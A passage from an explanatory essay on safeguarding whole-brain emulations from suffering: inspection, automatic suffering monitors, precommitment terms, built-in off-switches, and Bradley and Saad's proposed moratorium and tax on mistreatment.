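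Inspection would be easiest in the early years. On the rough figures given earlier, running one human brain a million times faster than normal would take at least 60,000 supercomputers like Fugaku, so only governments and very large companies could do it. Inspectors could find their data centres without much trouble, but getting into a government's would be harder.

If the hardware ever became cheap enough to own at home, effective inspection would require searching homes. Few countries accept random searches of private houses even to find abused children, and they are unlikely to accept them to protect software. Hanson suggests a less intrusive method. The police could make a short-lived copy of an officer and have it search private files and report only violations of the law. The copy would then be deleted, along with its memory of everything else it had seen. This protects privacy quite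 well, provided the suspect can trust the police not to keep the copy.

The inspector, whether human or not, would also have to recognise suffering in a running program. The two philosophers who wrote the 2025 paper had earlier proposed a way to do this, based on a variation of the neuron-replacement argument. Suppose engineers replace a brain's neurons with chips in stages, and the finished chip brain sees green where the original saw red. The colour must have changed noticeably between two nearly identical stages. By switching back and forth between those stages, the engineers could make the person's experience flip between red and green while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. The philosophers find this implausible and conclude that the chip brain's experiences are much like the original's.

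The signs of suffering in a human brain may also be signs of suffering in a faithful emulation of it. An automatic monitor could look for these signs and keep the emulation out of such states. Because it would run on the same hardware, it could react in milliseconds, faster than any outside rescuer could. It is the only one of these safeguards that could keep up with a victim running a million times faster than normal.

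Whoever controls the machine could remove the monitor. Bradley and Saad add that even a law-abiding company has an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. They also doubt that anyone could enforce licence agreements against every user and government. A monitor would therefore protect emulations from careless owners much better than from cruel ones, unless chip makers could build it in so deeply that only a well-equipped state could remove it.

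### Terms set in advance

A person about to be copied could set conditions. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction dated 2040, LoadBear offers a scan of his brain to anyone who wants to download it. In return, users must not torture him, must give him a reasonable chance to pay off the cost of running him, and must allow him uncensored contact with at least one of several outside bodies, such as the Government of Canada. They also need his consent before resetting him to an earlier state. He wants as many copies as possible in circulation so that at least one survives.

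LoadBear admits that a user could in theory ignore these safeguards, but argues that they would have little reason to, because a mistreated copy would refuse to work, and a user who kept one secretly would eventually have to delete it and risk prosecution. This reasoning makes sense for a user who wants the copy to work as a receptionist, but it does nothing to deter a sadist, who doesn't need the copy's cooperation. High speed would also make the contact clause almost useless. At a factor of one million, if an official took an hour to answer a complaint, the copy would experience a wait of 114 years.

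Built-in protections would be stronger than promises. Hanson thinks emulations would usually have a right to suicide, and a person could insist that any emulation of them be able to switch itself off at any time. A captor could then threaten it only with death. But a captor with full control of the file might find and disable the switch, or restart the emulation from a saved copy each time it switched itself off. This protection would make torture harder for unskilled captors, but a person could be certain of avoiding it only by refusing to be scanned.

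### Not creating such minds

Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion about emulations in general. They imagine a company that creates an emulation called Emma and tests whether she is safe to release. At one stage she lives through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. Without malice, the company deceives her, erases her memories, puts her through bereavement and betrayal to see how she reacts, and deletes unwanted copies. Bradley and Saad argue that this would wrong her in at least ten ways, and that the company would need a justification even if there were only a 1% chance that she has moral interests comparable to a human's. If they are right, ordinary product testing could cause more suffering than all sadists do.

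They suggest a worldwide moratorium on emulations and AI systems more advanced than today's best, at least until there is an adequate plan for making them safe and treating them well. They also call the option fleeting and perhaps unrealistic. One country or company could break the moratorium, and it would prevent whatever good such minds might do, including longer lives for people who want to be uploaded. A ban on human emulations, at least, would cause little disruption now, because nobody can make one and no company depends on selling them. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that people can think more impartially about emulations now than they will once mistreating them is profitable.

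Their milder proposals include banning only certain designs and taxing mistreatment. The tax would multiply how strongly a system shows signs of having moral interests by how badly its owner treats it if it does have them. If the measure of mistreatment counted subjective time, an hour of mistreatment at a million times ordinary speed would be taxed a million times as much as an hour at ordinary speed. That might persuade a company to redesign its tests, but a torturer wouldn't declare the mistreatment, and most people would want torture to be a crime rather than a taxable activity.

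The two philosophers used to view emulation more favorably. They argued in earlier work that it should take priority over other routes to advanced digital minds, because people could best tell whether an emulated mind was suffering. That advantage is real, but it would also help a torturer. Anyone who stole an emulation of a human being would know how to hurt it, but might have no idea how to hurt an unfamiliar kind of mind.
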